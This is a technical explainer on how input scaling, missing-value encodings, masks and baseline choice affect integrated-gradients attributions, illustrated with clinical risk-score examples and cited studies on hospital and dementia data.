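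Affine scale invariance also completes the symmetry argument for the straight-line path. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) cites a 2021 finding that other single-path methods also satisfy all the original axioms. Symmetry restricts the path only when two features have equal values in both the input and the baseline, so a method could follow a curve in other cases. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves that affine scale invariance rules out such curves. Symmetry forces a straight line from a baseline of all zeros to an input of all ones, and rescaling carries that line over to other endpoints. Sarpong and Commey caution that such results assume a fixed class of attribution methods and don't rule out methods outside it.

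### A baseline of zeros

Take a simple risk score,

$$\text{score}=0.02\cdot\text{pressure}+0.4\cdot\text{lactate},$$

for a patient with a pressure of 150 and a lactate of 4. With a baseline of zeros in raw units, the attributions are $0.02\times150=3.0$ for pressure and $0.4\times4=1.6$ for lactate.

Standardising the inputs with means of 120 and 1.5 and standard deviations of 20 and 2 changes the patient's values to 1.5 and 1.25, and the rewritten score is $0.4z_1+0.8z_2+3$. With a baseline of zeros in these units, the attributions are 0.6 and 1.0, so lactate now ranks first. The score is still the same function of the raw data, but zero now represents a patient with average pressure and lactate instead of one with no blood pressure. In standardised units, the old baseline is $(-6,-0.75)$, which gives attributions of $0.4\times7.5=3.0$ and $0.8\times2=1.6$, as the theorem requires.

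With min-max scaling, zero stands for the lowest values in the training data. If these are 80 and 0.5, the two features tie.

| Input units | Raw values at zero | Pressure | Lactate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0 and 0 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Standardised | 120 and 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Min-max | 80 and 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The table depends only on which raw value the scaling maps to zero, not on the standard deviations or ranges. Robust scaling subtracts the median, so it would put the baseline at the median. Max-abs scaling divides each feature by its largest absolute value, which leaves zero unchanged, so it would reproduce the first row.

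Comparing the output at the baseline across setups is more useful than checking completeness, which would again reveal nothing. Here that output is 0 with raw inputs, 3.0 with standardised inputs and 1.8 with min-max-scaled inputs.

The baseline can also change when the type of scaling stays the same. Suppose a second hospital treats sicker patients, whose mean lactate is 3. If its analysts standardise with their own means, the same patient's lactate gets an attribution of 0.4 and pressure, whose mean is unchanged, gets 0.6. The means also change if analysts compute them after filling in missing values with placeholders.

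An analyst can scale sequences using one mean for each feature or a separate mean for each time step. With one mean per feature, a baseline of zeros is a flat line in the original units. With a mean per time step, it is the average trajectory, such as a temperature that rises and falls in the days after surgery. Plotting the baseline in its original units takes a minute and shows which of these the input is being compared with. An analyst can also include the scaling in the function being explained and specify the baseline in raw units.

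### Retraining on scaled inputs

Scaling the inputs before training can change which function of the raw data a network learns, even if the baseline stays fixed in raw units. In the example with two thermometers, suppose the second reports in tenths of a degree. If we measure both readings from their means, then $x_2=10x_1$ throughout the training data. The model has to predict the temperature in degrees, so any weights with $w_1+10w_2=1$ fit perfectly.

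A tiny penalty on the squared weights selects the smallest such pair, $w_1=1/101$ and $w_2=10/101$. With the mean as the baseline, the second thermometer then gets 99% of the total attribution. After standardising, the two inputs are identical, so the penalty splits the weight evenly and each thermometer gets 50%. The split also depends on the training algorithm. If both raw-unit weights started at zero and there were no penalty, Adam, which adapts its step size to each weight, would move them equally to $1/11$, and the second thermometer would get 91%.

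For some kinds of model, changing the units of the inputs can leave the attributions unchanged. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2024) predicts house values in New Taipei City from six features with a Gaussian process, a model that bases its predictions on how similar a new case is to the training cases. It explains the prediction for one house outside the training set, with the average house as the baseline. The attributions were identical with and without normalisation. The paper concludes that when normalising does change attributions, the cause is the way training tunes the model.

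Their model is well suited to giving this result because it has a separate length scale for each feature, which sets how far apart two values must be to count as different. If a feature's values and its length scale grow by the same factor, every similarity stays the same. A neural network could compensate for rescaling through its first-layer weights, but the initial weights, the training algorithm and any weight penalty make exact compensation unlikely.

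### Simulations with known effects

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested how input scaling affects neural network attributions, using simulated data with known feature effects. The outcome was the sum of separate effects from 12 independent, normally distributed features, plus noise. The feature means were drawn from between −2 and 2. Koenen and Wright trained dense networks, which have no recurrence or attention, on unscaled, standardised and max-abs-scaled inputs, and repeated each setup 200 times. They then measured how well each feature's attributions correlated with its true effects over 1,000 test records.

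Scaling had little effect on the models' predictive accuracy. The share of variance explained was 0.91 to 0.92 for linear effects, 0.74 to 0.75 for piecewise linear effects and 0.57 to 0.60 for effects with jumps. But with a baseline of zeros, attributions were less accurate and less stable for the unscaled and max-abs-scaled inputs, and these problems grew as the effects became more complex. Using each feature's mean as the baseline largely fixed them. This suggests that the position of the baseline mattered more than the units, since zero represents the same raw record in unscaled and max-abs-scaled inputs.

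Their correlation measure would miss the reversal between pressure and lactate. Moving the baseline in that example adds the same constant to every patient's attribution for a given feature, which leaves the correlation at exactly 1. The same is true of any model that is a sum of one-feature functions. The damage in the simulations must therefore have another source, probably interactions that the networks learned by mistake, which affect the gradients along the path between zero and the data. Some of it could also be numerical error, because they approximated the integral with 50 samples.

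The mean baseline does not fix feature rankings, however. In another simulation, Koenen and Wright used 20 features, half of them irrelevant, and checked whether the ten largest absolute attributions for each record belonged to the relevant features. Integrated gradients with a mean baseline did noticeably worse than methods that average over many baselines. One reason may be that a relevant feature gets almost no attribution in a record where its value is close to the mean.

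The simulated features were also independent of each other, so the study could not detect attribution shifting between redundant features, such as two thermometers. Hospital measurements are often strongly correlated, so retraining could well have a larger effect on their attributions.

An older study of other explanation methods gives more confusing results. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, compared LIME and SHAP with the "true" importance scores of simple classifiers on 20 datasets. For logistic regression, LIME's average rank correlation with the true scores was 0.50 after standardising and 0.15 after min-max scaling, though predictive performance hardly changed. For naive Bayes, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.64. The paper does not explain why scaling mattered so much more for logistic regression.

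A likely reason is that the study's true scores for logistic regression depend on the scaling. Each score is a coefficient times the scaled input value, which is exactly the integrated-gradients attribution for the logit with a baseline of zeros. In the pressure and lactate example, the true scores would change from row to row of the table. For naive Bayes, the true scores are ratios of probability densities, which are the same in any units. The study is therefore weak evidence that scaling makes explanations less accurate.

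### Logarithms and bins

Analysts often take the logarithm of skewed measurements such as lactate. The theorem does not cover this, because a straight path in log units is curved in raw units. For example, if $F=x_1x_2$, the input is $(4,5)$ and the baseline is $(1,1)$, the attributions in raw units are $3\times3=9$ for $x_1$ and $4\times2.5=10$ for $x_2$. If the network instead receives $\ln x_1$ and $x_2$, the average of $x_1$ along the path falls from 2.5 to $3/\ln 4\approx2.16$. The attribution of $x_2$ then falls to $4\times2.16\approx8.7$, and that of $x_1$ rises to 10.3.

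The ranking reverses even though the function of the raw data, the input and the baseline are the same. Only the path from the baseline to the input differs, so the reversal belongs with changes of comparison. It requires an interaction between features. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each attribution is the change in that feature's function between baseline and input, whatever the path.

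Taking logarithms also makes the meaning of a baseline of zeros depend on the original unit, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. For lactate, zero means 1 mmol/L if the laboratory reports in mmol/L, but about 0.11 mmol/L if it reports in mg/dL. The function $\ln(1+x)$ keeps zero at zero, though the shape of the curve still depends on the unit.

Binning an input removes the gradient with respect to its raw value. If a model receives only whether lactate is below 2, between 2 and 4, or above 4, its output is constant within each bin. The gradient with respect to raw lactate is therefore zero everywhere except at the jumps between bins, where it does not exist. Analysts instead compute attributions for the columns of zeros and ones that represent the bins, so the integration path passes through records that are, for example, half in one bin and half in another. If the patient's lactate is 3.9 and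 the baseline is 2.1, both values fall in the same bin and lactate gets zero attribution. If the patient's lactate is 4.1, the values fall in different bins, and lactate's attribution reflects whatever difference the model has learned between them.

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) shows that binning can have large effects on SHAP. They kept an income classifier fixed and grouped ages into 12 bins of equal width, replacing each age with the median of its bin. For one person, age dropped from first to fifth in importance. The rank of age changed by as many as 20 places, and merging White people with either Black or Asian people in one category could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing.

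These results do not carry over directly to integrated gradients. SHAP compares a person with a sample of other people, so an unusual age can become ordinary once it shares a bin with common ones. The classifier was also built from decision trees, which have no useful gradients. The closest equivalent for integrated gradients is a bin that contains both the patient's value and the baseline value.

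Retraining on a different encoding can also change the model. For categorical features with 12 levels, Koenen and Wright's networks explained 48% of the variance when each level had its own column, and 37% when a single column held the level's number.

### Normalising each sequence inside the model

Some models first normalise each sequence with its own mean and spread. The theorem does not apply to this step, because the scaling constants depend on the sequence, so they change along the path. Wei and Wu (2026), in *Attributing Preprocessing Invariance in Spectral Foundation Models*, examined 18 released configurations of models for spectra, audio, heart, brain and pulse signals. In 12 of them, normalisation removed at least some of the differences in overall level and scale between inputs.

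Let a sequence $x$ of one feature have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The model replaces each value with $(x_t-\mu)/\sqrt{s^2+\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the path from a baseline of zeros, the sequence $\alpha x$ has mean $\alpha\mu$ and standard deviation $\alpha s$, so its normalised values are

$$\frac{\alpha(x_t-\mu)}{\sqrt{\alpha^2s^2+\varepsilon}} .$$

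Once $\alpha s$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the $\alpha$ cancels and the normalised values approach $(x_t-\mu)/s$. Wei and Wu prove more generally that, for $\varepsilon=0$, two sequences have the same normalised values exactly when one is a shifted and positively rescaled copy of the other, so $\alpha x$ and $x$ have the same normalised values for every $\alpha>0$.

Nearly all of the change in output therefore happens very close to the baseline. With $s=1$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the normalised values are already at 98.8% of their final size when $\alpha=0.02$. A sum with 50 steps evaluates its first gradient at that point, so it misses almost the whole change. If the rest of the network is linear, the attributions add up to only 3% of the difference in output. They reach 49% with 300 steps and 95% with about 3,200. The trapezoid rule also uses the steep gradient at $\alpha=0$,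 so it overshoots, giving 319% with 50 steps.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives a related result for a simpler method that multiplies the input by the gradient at that input. Tracing these scores back through a normalisation layer shrinks their total to a fraction $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+s^2)$ of its value, about 0.001% for the numbers above.

More integration steps make the total correct, but the individual attributions can still be strange. Suppose the input is the sequence $(1,1,3,3)$, which has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the model returns the last normalised value. The output is 1 for this sequence and 0 for the baseline of zeros. Exact integration gives attributions of −0.25, −0.25, −8.9 and 10.4. They sum to 1, but the last two are each about ten times as large as the output and have opposite signs.

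These large values build up along the flat part of the path, where contributions of opposite sign cancel in the total. The spread at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha$ times the spread at $x$, so each gradient is about $1/\alpha$ times as large. The attributions also depend on $\varepsilon$. Reducing it to $10^{-8}$ changes the prediction by less than 0.00001, but the last two attributions become −14.1 and 15.6.

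The simplest remedy is to treat normalisation as preprocessing and explain only the part of the model after it. The input in the example is then $(-1,-1,1,1)$, and a baseline of zeros gives attributions of 0, 0, 0 and 1. This changes the comparison, because zero now represents each patient's own average, and the attributions leave out the earlier readings' effect on the mean and spread. For most purposes, they are still much easier to interpret.

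Other remedies are less reliable. Ali and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant when they compute gradients, which works for their simpler method. With integrated gradients, the attributions in the example would then sum to 6.4 instead of 1. Moving the baseline to the population mean doesn't help either if that mean is constant over time, because any constant sequence has zero spread. A baseline that varies over time, such as another patient's record, usually avoids the problem. Batch normalisation does not cause the problem at prediction time, because it uses the same stored constants for every input.

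Wei and Wu recommend checking what a normalisation removes by applying it to an input and to a transformed copy, then comparing the results. An analyst can adapt this check by running the model on $x$ and $x/2$. If the outputs are almost identical for nearly every record, the model's output is probably flat along most of the path from zero.

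## Encoding missing values

Most cells in a table of hospital records are empty because clinicians don't run tests such as lactate every few minutes. In the MIMIC-III intensive-care database, most features are missing more than 90% of the time, according to *Conditional Generation of Medical Time Series for Extrapolation to Underrepresented Populations* (2022). Most networks need a number in every cell, so analysts fill each gap with a placeholder, such as the feature's mean, an impossible value or a copy of the last reading. Integrated gradients treats the placeholder like any other input, so a test that nobody ran can get a large attribution.

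### When the placeholder equals the baseline

If the placeholder for a missing value equals the baseline, the missing value gets zero attribution by construction, whatever the model has learned about missing values. With any other placeholder, it can get nonzero attribution. The placeholder and the baseline often coincide by accident. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that analysts often choose a baseline of zeros. In standardised units, zero is also the mean, which is a popular placeholder.

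Some researchers want cells that match the baseline to receive no attribution. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves that if the baseline is a healthy version of the same medical input, all attribution falls on the places where the input and baseline differ. With missing data, the same property can make a missing value look irrelevant when it isn't.

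Suppose a laboratory test has readings at 4 of 24 hours. In standardised units, the readings are 1, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and the model's output is 0.05 times the sum of the 24 hourly values. Because the model is linear, the attribution for each hour is 0.05 times that hour's value minus its baseline value. The table shows the total absolute attributions.

| Placeholder | Baseline | Four readings | Twenty gaps | Gaps' share |
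|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0% |
| −1 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 87% |
| −1 | −1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | −1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 77% |

In the second row, each of the 20 gaps has an attribution of only −0.05, but together they add up to −1. In the third row, the gaps' attributions are again 0, but those of the readings have changed. The attribution of the −0.5 reading goes from −0.025 to +0.025, because the reading is below 0 but above −1.

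Changing the placeholder from 0 to −1 also lowers this patient's output from 0.10 to −0.90. But if every patient has 20 gaps, adding 1.00 to the model's intercept restores every prediction, so an accuracy table would show no difference between the two encodings. The gaps would still account for 87% of the total, because adding a constant does not affect the gradients.

A gap can also have an attribution of zero and still affect the prediction. Suppose the model has learned to recognise the placeholder 0 and subtracts 0.03 for every hour without a test. A baseline of zeros then represents a patient who was never tested, so the model subtracts 0.03 for each of the 24 hours. A reading of 1 has an attribution of 0.08, of which 0.05 is for its value and 0.03 is for having been measured. The gaps still get zero, so the effect of missingness appears in the attributions of the measured cells.

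### Constants, and when to insert them

A flexible model can detect a placeholder even when it is the mean, which seems the most neutral choice. Real readings vary, so a value that recurs exactly in thousands of records probably stands for a missing reading. In *ITU-DESC*, Kavaklı and Tek (2026) make this argument about a dementia risk score and therefore avoid constant placeholders.

The effect of encoding missing values as −1 depends on whether this is done before or after standardisation. After standardisation, −1 is the value of a reading one standard deviation below the mean, so a model without a missingness mask will tend to confuse gaps with low readings. A −1 in the raw data is much easier to distinguish because it is an impossible blood pressure. If the mean pressure is 120 and the standard deviation is 20, a raw −1 becomes −6.05 when standardised. In a linear model with a baseline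 of zeros, each gap then gets about six times the attribution of a reading of 100.

That calculation uses the mean and standard deviation of the observed readings. A common error is to fill the gaps first and compute both from the filled column. If half the readings are missing, the mean of the filled column is

$$\tfrac12(120)+\tfrac12(-1)=59.5,$$

and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12(20^2)+60.5^2}\approx 62.1 .$$

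An average reading of 120 therefore becomes $(120-59.5)/62.1\approx0.97$ instead of 0, and the placeholder becomes −0.97. A baseline of zeros now corresponds to a pressure of 59.5, which would be an emergency in most patients.

The error is larger for features that staff measure rarely. An average reading becomes 0.30 if 10% of the values are missing and 2.96 if 90% are, and the corresponding baselines are pressures of about 108 and 11. If the model's raw-unit weight is the same in both cases, an average reading gets nine times as much attribution in the second, so rare tests look more important. The error arises because the baseline stays at zero after standardisation has changed which raw value zero represents. Standardisation itself is harmless because of affine scale invariance.

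An analyst can detect this by computing the mean and standard deviation of each scaled feature over only its observed training values. They should be 0 and 1, but here they would be 0.97 and 0.32. The analyst can fix it by computing the scaling constants from observed values, scaling the data, and then inserting the placeholders.

### Filling gaps from other readings

Carrying the last value forward gives the model a plausible number at every hour, but without a mask the model can't easily distinguish a new reading from an old one. Suppose the four readings above come at hours 1, 7, 13 and 19, and each also fills the next five hours. With a baseline of zeros, the readings still get a total absolute attribution of 0.15, while the gaps get 0.75, or 83% of the total, which is nearly as much as with a placeholder of −1.

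This credit is less worrying because it can be traced to the original readings. If the analyst includes the copying step in the function being explained and fills the baseline in the same way, then by the chain rule each original reading's attribution is the sum of its copies' attributions. The four readings then get 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and −0.15. A reading carried forward for many hours gets more credit than one that staff soon replace, which is reasonable if the model uses the carried value at every hour.

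Linear interpolation works similarly, except that each filled cell depends on the readings before and after it, which share its credit. Other models let an old value decay towards the mean. *Missingness as Signal* (2026) describes GRU-D, a recurrent network that learns the decay rates and also receives a mask. If the baseline is the mean, a gap's credit shrinks as the reading before it gets older.

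The choice of encoding can affect accuracy, but not consistently. In *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2019) compared several encodings on MIMIC-III, all but one with a mask. For predicting death in hospital, the AUROC was 0.840 with median placeholders and a mask, and 0.856 with interpolation and a mask. For predicting diagnosis categories, both scored about 0.85. On the subset of patients from one monitoring system, the median did slightly better for mortality (0.842 against 0.837), but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

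Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for each gap from a statistical model of the other features. These values can carry information about the patient, but the attributions may assign it to the wrong feature. Suppose a brain scan is missing and the imputation model estimates its result as 0.8 times a spinal-fluid result. The prediction model's output is 0.5 times the scan result plus 0.2 times the fluid result. If the fluid result is 1 and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients attributes 0.4 to the missing scan and 0.2 to the fluid result. If the function being explained includes the imputation step, integrated gradients attributes the whole 0.6 to the fluid result.

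When we average over draws, the total attribution also depends on whether we average before or after taking absolute values. In the 24-hour example, if we fill each gap with an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, a single set of draws gives the gaps a total absolute attribution of about 0.80. Averaging the signed attributions over 20 sets before taking absolute values reduces this total to about 0.18, while taking absolute values first leaves it at about 0.80 however many sets we use.

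*Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) found that filling in missing features before computing Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates, systematically biased the results. The mean squared error was up to 3.1 times that of methods that don't impute. The data came from several sites, each missing whole blocks of features, so the size of the error may differ for integrated gradients on a single hospital's records.

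### Learned tokens and models that skip gaps

A transformer can represent a missing value with a learned token, a vector that training adjusts along with the model's other weights. The model can learn whichever response to missing values improves its predictions most. The missing value's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the vector's components. This sum is zero if the baseline is the same token, but usually not if the baseline is a vector of zeros.

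*BiPETE* (2025), a transformer that predicts alcohol and substance use disorder from health records, uses a baseline made of padding tokens, which normally fill unused positions in a sequence. The baseline keeps the original record's visit and timing vectors, so the attributions measure the contribution of the medical codes with visit timing held fixed. If a patient's visits become more frequent, for example, that change in timing receives no attribution.

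Other models leave gaps out of the computation. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues, 2026) uses masked attention, which stops the network from drawing on missing cells. There is then no placeholder to receive an attribution, but a gap can still change the attributions of the observed values. For example, in a model that averages the available readings, each of the four readings above gets an attribution equal to a quarter of its value. If the last reading were missing, each remaining one would get a third of its value, so the attribution of a reading of 1 would rise from 0.25 to 0.33.

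### Missingness masks

A missingness mask marks which values were observed. With it, the model can learn separate effects for a reading's value and its presence, without inferring presence from the placeholder. But the mask is also an input, so it needs its own baseline and gets its own attribution.

Suppose the placeholder in the 24-hour example is 0 and the model adds 0.03 for every hour with a reading. If the baseline for the values is all zeros, the readings' values contribute a net 0.10, and the mask's contribution depends on the mask's own baseline.

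| Mask baseline | Values | Mask | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hour measured | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Same hours measured | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Every hour measured | 0.10 | −0.60 | −0.50 |

The model adds 0.03 to its output for each reading, whichever baseline is used. The input has four readings, so its mask raises the output relative to the first baseline, which has none, and lowers it relative to the last, which has 24.

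#### Half-observed values

When the mask baseline is 0 and an observed value's mask is 1, every point strictly between the ends of the path has a fractional mask, such as 0.5. These inputs are impossible, and no training record contains them, because a reading is either observed or missing. Other intermediate inputs can also be unrealistic, as Jang and colleagues observed about shrunken time series, but a shrunken reading is still possible.

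Suppose the output is $v\,h(m)$, where $v$ is a reading's value, $m$ is its mask, $h(0)=0$ and $h(1)=1$. The model uses the value if the reading is real and ignores it otherwise. For the input $(1,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$, the attributions are

$$A_v=\int_0^1 h(\alpha)\,d\alpha,\qquad A_m=1-\int_0^1 h(\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

If $h$ is a straight line, the value and the mask each get 0.5. If $h$ rises steeply near 0.1, the value gets about 0.9 and the mask 0.1. If it rises steeply near 0.9, these numbers swap. All three models make the same prediction for every real record, because real masks contain only zeros and ones. Training data therefore can't determine the split, which will depend on the architecture and the random initialisation.

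Adding the two attributions solves the problem here because they always sum to 1, but it doesn't help if one feature's mask interacts with another feature's value. For example, a model might treat a normal temperature differently when a doctor has ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The behaviour of $h$ between 0 and 1 then affects how much credit temperature and the blood culture each get, even after adding each feature's value and mask attributions.

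#### Keeping the pattern fixed

A baseline with the same missingness pattern as the input avoids fractional masks. Zhang and colleagues used one when they applied integrated gradients to hospital records. Their baseline is a patient measured at the same times, with every value set to the median. The mask doesn't change along the path, so it gets no attribution. The attributions therefore describe what the values contributed, given when staff took the measurements.

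The network also receives the time since each feature's last measurement. An analyst who changes the mask in the baseline should change these times to match. Otherwise, the baseline may mark a lactate reading as new while also recording it as ten hours old.

Keeping the pattern fixed leaves out the effect of the pattern itself, but this takes only two extra runs of the model to measure. Let $F(v,m)$ be the output for values $v$ and mask $m$, and let $v'$ hold the median everywhere, including in the gaps. Then

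$$F(v,m)-F(v',0)=\big[F(v,m)-F(v',m)\big]+\big[F(v',m)-F(v',0)\big].$$

Integrated gradients with the fixed-pattern baseline divides the first bracket among the values. The second bracket is the effect of having this pattern of measurements instead of none, and running the model on two records with valid masks gives its value. In the example, the brackets are 0.10 and 0.12. The record with no measurements may still be unlike any real patient, so a typical pattern of measurements may be a better comparison.

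#### Whose credit is it?

Whether to add the mask's attribution to the feature's depends on the question. If a hospital wants to know what it would lose without its lactate data, the two should be added, because both would disappear. If a doctor wants to know whether the patient's lactate level raised the predicted risk, they should be kept separate, because the sum can hide the level's effect. For example, if ordering the test contributes 0.03 and the reassuring result contributes −0.03, the sum is zero even though both affected the prediction. Showing both attributions beside their sum avoids this.

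Masks for different features can also be redundant. One blood sample often produces a dozen results, so their masks are nearly identical, like the readings of the two thermometers in the earlier example. If the model is retrained, the attribution for ordering the panel could easily shift from sodium's mask to potassium's. A separate score for the whole panel's masks should be more stable than a score for each test's mask.

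### When a gap is information

Credit for missingness can be valid, because a doctor's decision to order a test often depends on the patient's condition. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of hospital data, reports that staff usually collect blood samples early in the morning so that the results are ready for the daily round. A sample taken at another hour may mean that someone is worried about the patient. The time at which staff order a test predicts mortality, in some cases better than the result does.

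The review also describes a case in which this misled researchers. They first attributed a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' blood glucose to biology, but later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

In some tasks, knowing which values were measured provides most of the useful information. *Conditional Generation of Medical Time Series for Extrapolation to Underrepresented Populations* trained a classifier on MIMIC-III to predict ventilation, once with values and masks and once with masks alone. The AUROC was only marginally lower with masks alone. If the attributions for the classifier trained on both fell mainly on the masks, they would probably describe it correctly. Training a mask-only model is also an easy way to find out how informative missingness is in a new dataset.

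In a hospital, the presence of a test may suggest that a patient is sick, but in other settings missing values can be associated with higher risk. Kavaklı and Tek studied about 500,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank, most of whom were in their forties to sixties when they joined. Of the 38 predictors in their dementia score, 37 had missing values, and all 37 were missing more often in people who later developed dementia. For 33 of them, the association remained after adjustment for age, sex, education and several other factors. Dementia incidence was 1.76% among participants with no missing predictors and 3.61% among those missing three or four. In a voluntary study, a missing value may suggest that the participant found the assessment difficult.

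Kavaklı and Tek wanted a score that did not rely on such patterns, because another population might not share them. They filled each gap with a value drawn at random from other participants. This makes gaps hard to recognise, but it also adds noise and weakens the relations between features. An earlier dementia score had an AUROC of 0.841 with randomly filled gaps and 0.847 when the gaps were visible to the model, so the loss was small. The top and bottom of the new model's feature ranking stayed the same in a check that made the gaps visible to it.

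More elaborate imputation doesn't necessarily hide which values were missing. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a transformer to fill in 39 laboratory measurements before a second model made predictions, and notes that the second model could still partly recover this information.

Whether a model should use missingness depends on where the model will be used. A mask may make it more accurate in a hospital with stable test-ordering habits. But if the hospital introduces automatic daily blood tests, a test will no longer mean that a doctor was worried, and the model may become less accurate. Large attributions to the mask are a useful warning of this risk.

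### Phantom attribution in a dementia model

Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, measured what he calls phantom attribution, the share of total absolute attribution that falls on absent inputs, in this case tests that nobody performed. In the 24-hour example, this share would be 87% with a placeholder of −1 and a baseline of zeros.

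Kamalov trained transformers to predict which of 307 people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. All 307 had complete data, and 91 developed dementia in that time. He then hid every combination of four kinds of data: MRI, amyloid scans, spinal-fluid tests and a genetic test. He never hid cognitive scores or demographic data.

Kamalov computed Shapley values for whole modalities, not integrated gradients. A Shapley value averages the effect of adding a modality over every possible set of the others. Like integrated gradients, it requires a baseline, and he used two. The first sets every modality to its training mean, and the second averages over a sample of training participants.

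| Strategy | AUROC with missing data | Phantom share, mean baseline | Phantom share, sample baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.178 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.892 | 0.207 | 0.226 |
| Mean plus missingness indicator | 0.897 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| Learned token | 0.893 | 0.197 | 0.135 |
| Leaving the modality out | 0.895 | 0.190 | 0.131 |

The five strategies predicted about equally well, and the differences in AUROC were within the confidence intervals. With complete data, the AUROCs were between 0.907 and 0.916.

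Mean imputation seems to eliminate phantom attribution (attribution to absent modalities) under the mean baseline, but only because the placeholder and the baseline are the same. Under the sample baseline, absent modalities get 17.8% of the total attribution. With an indicator, a mask with one entry per modality, their share hardly changed between baselines. It was the lowest share under the sample baseline, though not significantly lower than with the learned token or with the modality left out.

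The phantom share grew roughly in proportion to the number of missing modalities. Under the sample baseline, it was 5% to 10% with one modality absent and 28% to 45% with all four absent. A missing amyloid scan received the most attribution and a missing genetic test the least, which matches how much the modalities affected the model's predictions. Restoring the scan changed the predicted probability by at least 0.10 in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on the strategy, compared with 3% to 10% for the genetic test.

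Phantom attribution can also carry over into written explanations. Kamalov gave the attributions to language models and asked them to write reports for doctors. Three open-weight models acknowledged only 48% of the missing modalities when the prompt did not name them, and 88% when it did. The odds that a claim cited a missing modality as evidence doubled as the phantom share went from 0 to 1, which implies that the odds rise by only about 7% for every ten percentage points. Naming the missing modalities in the prompt seems to matter much more than the phantom share.

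Kamalov cautions that the phantom share includes credit for invented values but may also include credit for the fact that a test is missing, which can be real information. He concludes that his data can't separate the two.

However, informative absence seems unlikely to explain the main results. Every participant had all of the tests, and Kamalov hid every combination of tests for each participant, so the gaps were unrelated to who would develop dementia. He also trained the learned-token and leave-out models with randomly removed modalities. Their phantom share may instead arise because the modalities are correlated. When the amyloid scan is missing, a good model infers part of its result from the spinal fluid, whereas the sample baseline supplies scans from unrelated people. The difference then counts as credit for the missing scan. Training a second model on records with natural gaps and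 comparing its phantom share with the first model's would give some indication of how much informative absence adds.

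## Choosing the baseline

Kamalov's two baselines gave missing tests different shares of the attribution because each was a different point of comparison for the participant. Every input's attribution depends on the baseline in this way, because attributions sum to $F(x)-F(x')$ and so explain why the output is $F(x)$ instead of the baseline's output, $F(x')$.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 climate study in which the choice of baseline changed the whole explanation. The study's network predicted the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. With a map of zeros as the baseline, the attributions explained why the network predicted 15.4°C instead of 0°C, and covered much of the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880, they explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and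 highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. With the 2025 map, the attributions were small and explained why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler than 2025.

All three baselines are defensible. Higgs and colleagues add that, in earlier regression studies, integrated gradients and SHAP gave almost identical results with the same baseline. The choice of baseline may therefore matter more than which of these two methods is used, at least when features don't interact strongly.

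### Five candidates

Take a simple risk score,

$$\text{score}=\text{lactate}+(\text{potassium}-4)^2 ,$$

in which both low and high potassium are dangerous. Today the patient has a lactate of 5.5 and a potassium of 6, so the score is 9.5. Yesterday the values were 3 and 6. A healthy person has 1 and 4. In the training data, the average lactate is 2, and potassium is 3 in half of the records and 5 in the other half.

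| Baseline | Output at baseline | Lactate | Potassium |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros, raw units | 16 | 5.5 | −12 |
| Training mean | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Healthy person | 1 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Same patient yesterday | 7 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Average over training records | 3 (average) | 3.5 | 3 |

**All zeros.** This baseline compares the patient's record with a record of zeros. It is easy to construct, but the comparison is rarely useful when the inputs are in raw units. A potassium of zero is fatal, so the patient's dangerously high potassium gets a large negative attribution. After standardising, zero is the training mean, which the next paragraph covers.

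With **the training mean** as the baseline, the attributions explain how the patient differs from the average record. Computing the mean takes only one pass over the training data, but the result may not resemble any real patient. In the example above, no training record has the mean potassium of 4, which is also the safest value. Averaging sequences makes this problem worse. If every patient has a high fever for one day, but on different days, the average is a long, mild fever that no patient had. When the data follow a regular cycle, a separate mean for each time of day or season can help, and Higgs and colleagues suggest a daily-varying average for weather.

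Using a typical healthy case as the baseline often comes closest to showing what a doctor wants to know, which is how the patient differs from someone who is well. But somebody has to define "well" for every feature and time step. A healthy person may also differ from the patient in age or body size, and the attributions then include the model's response to those differences.

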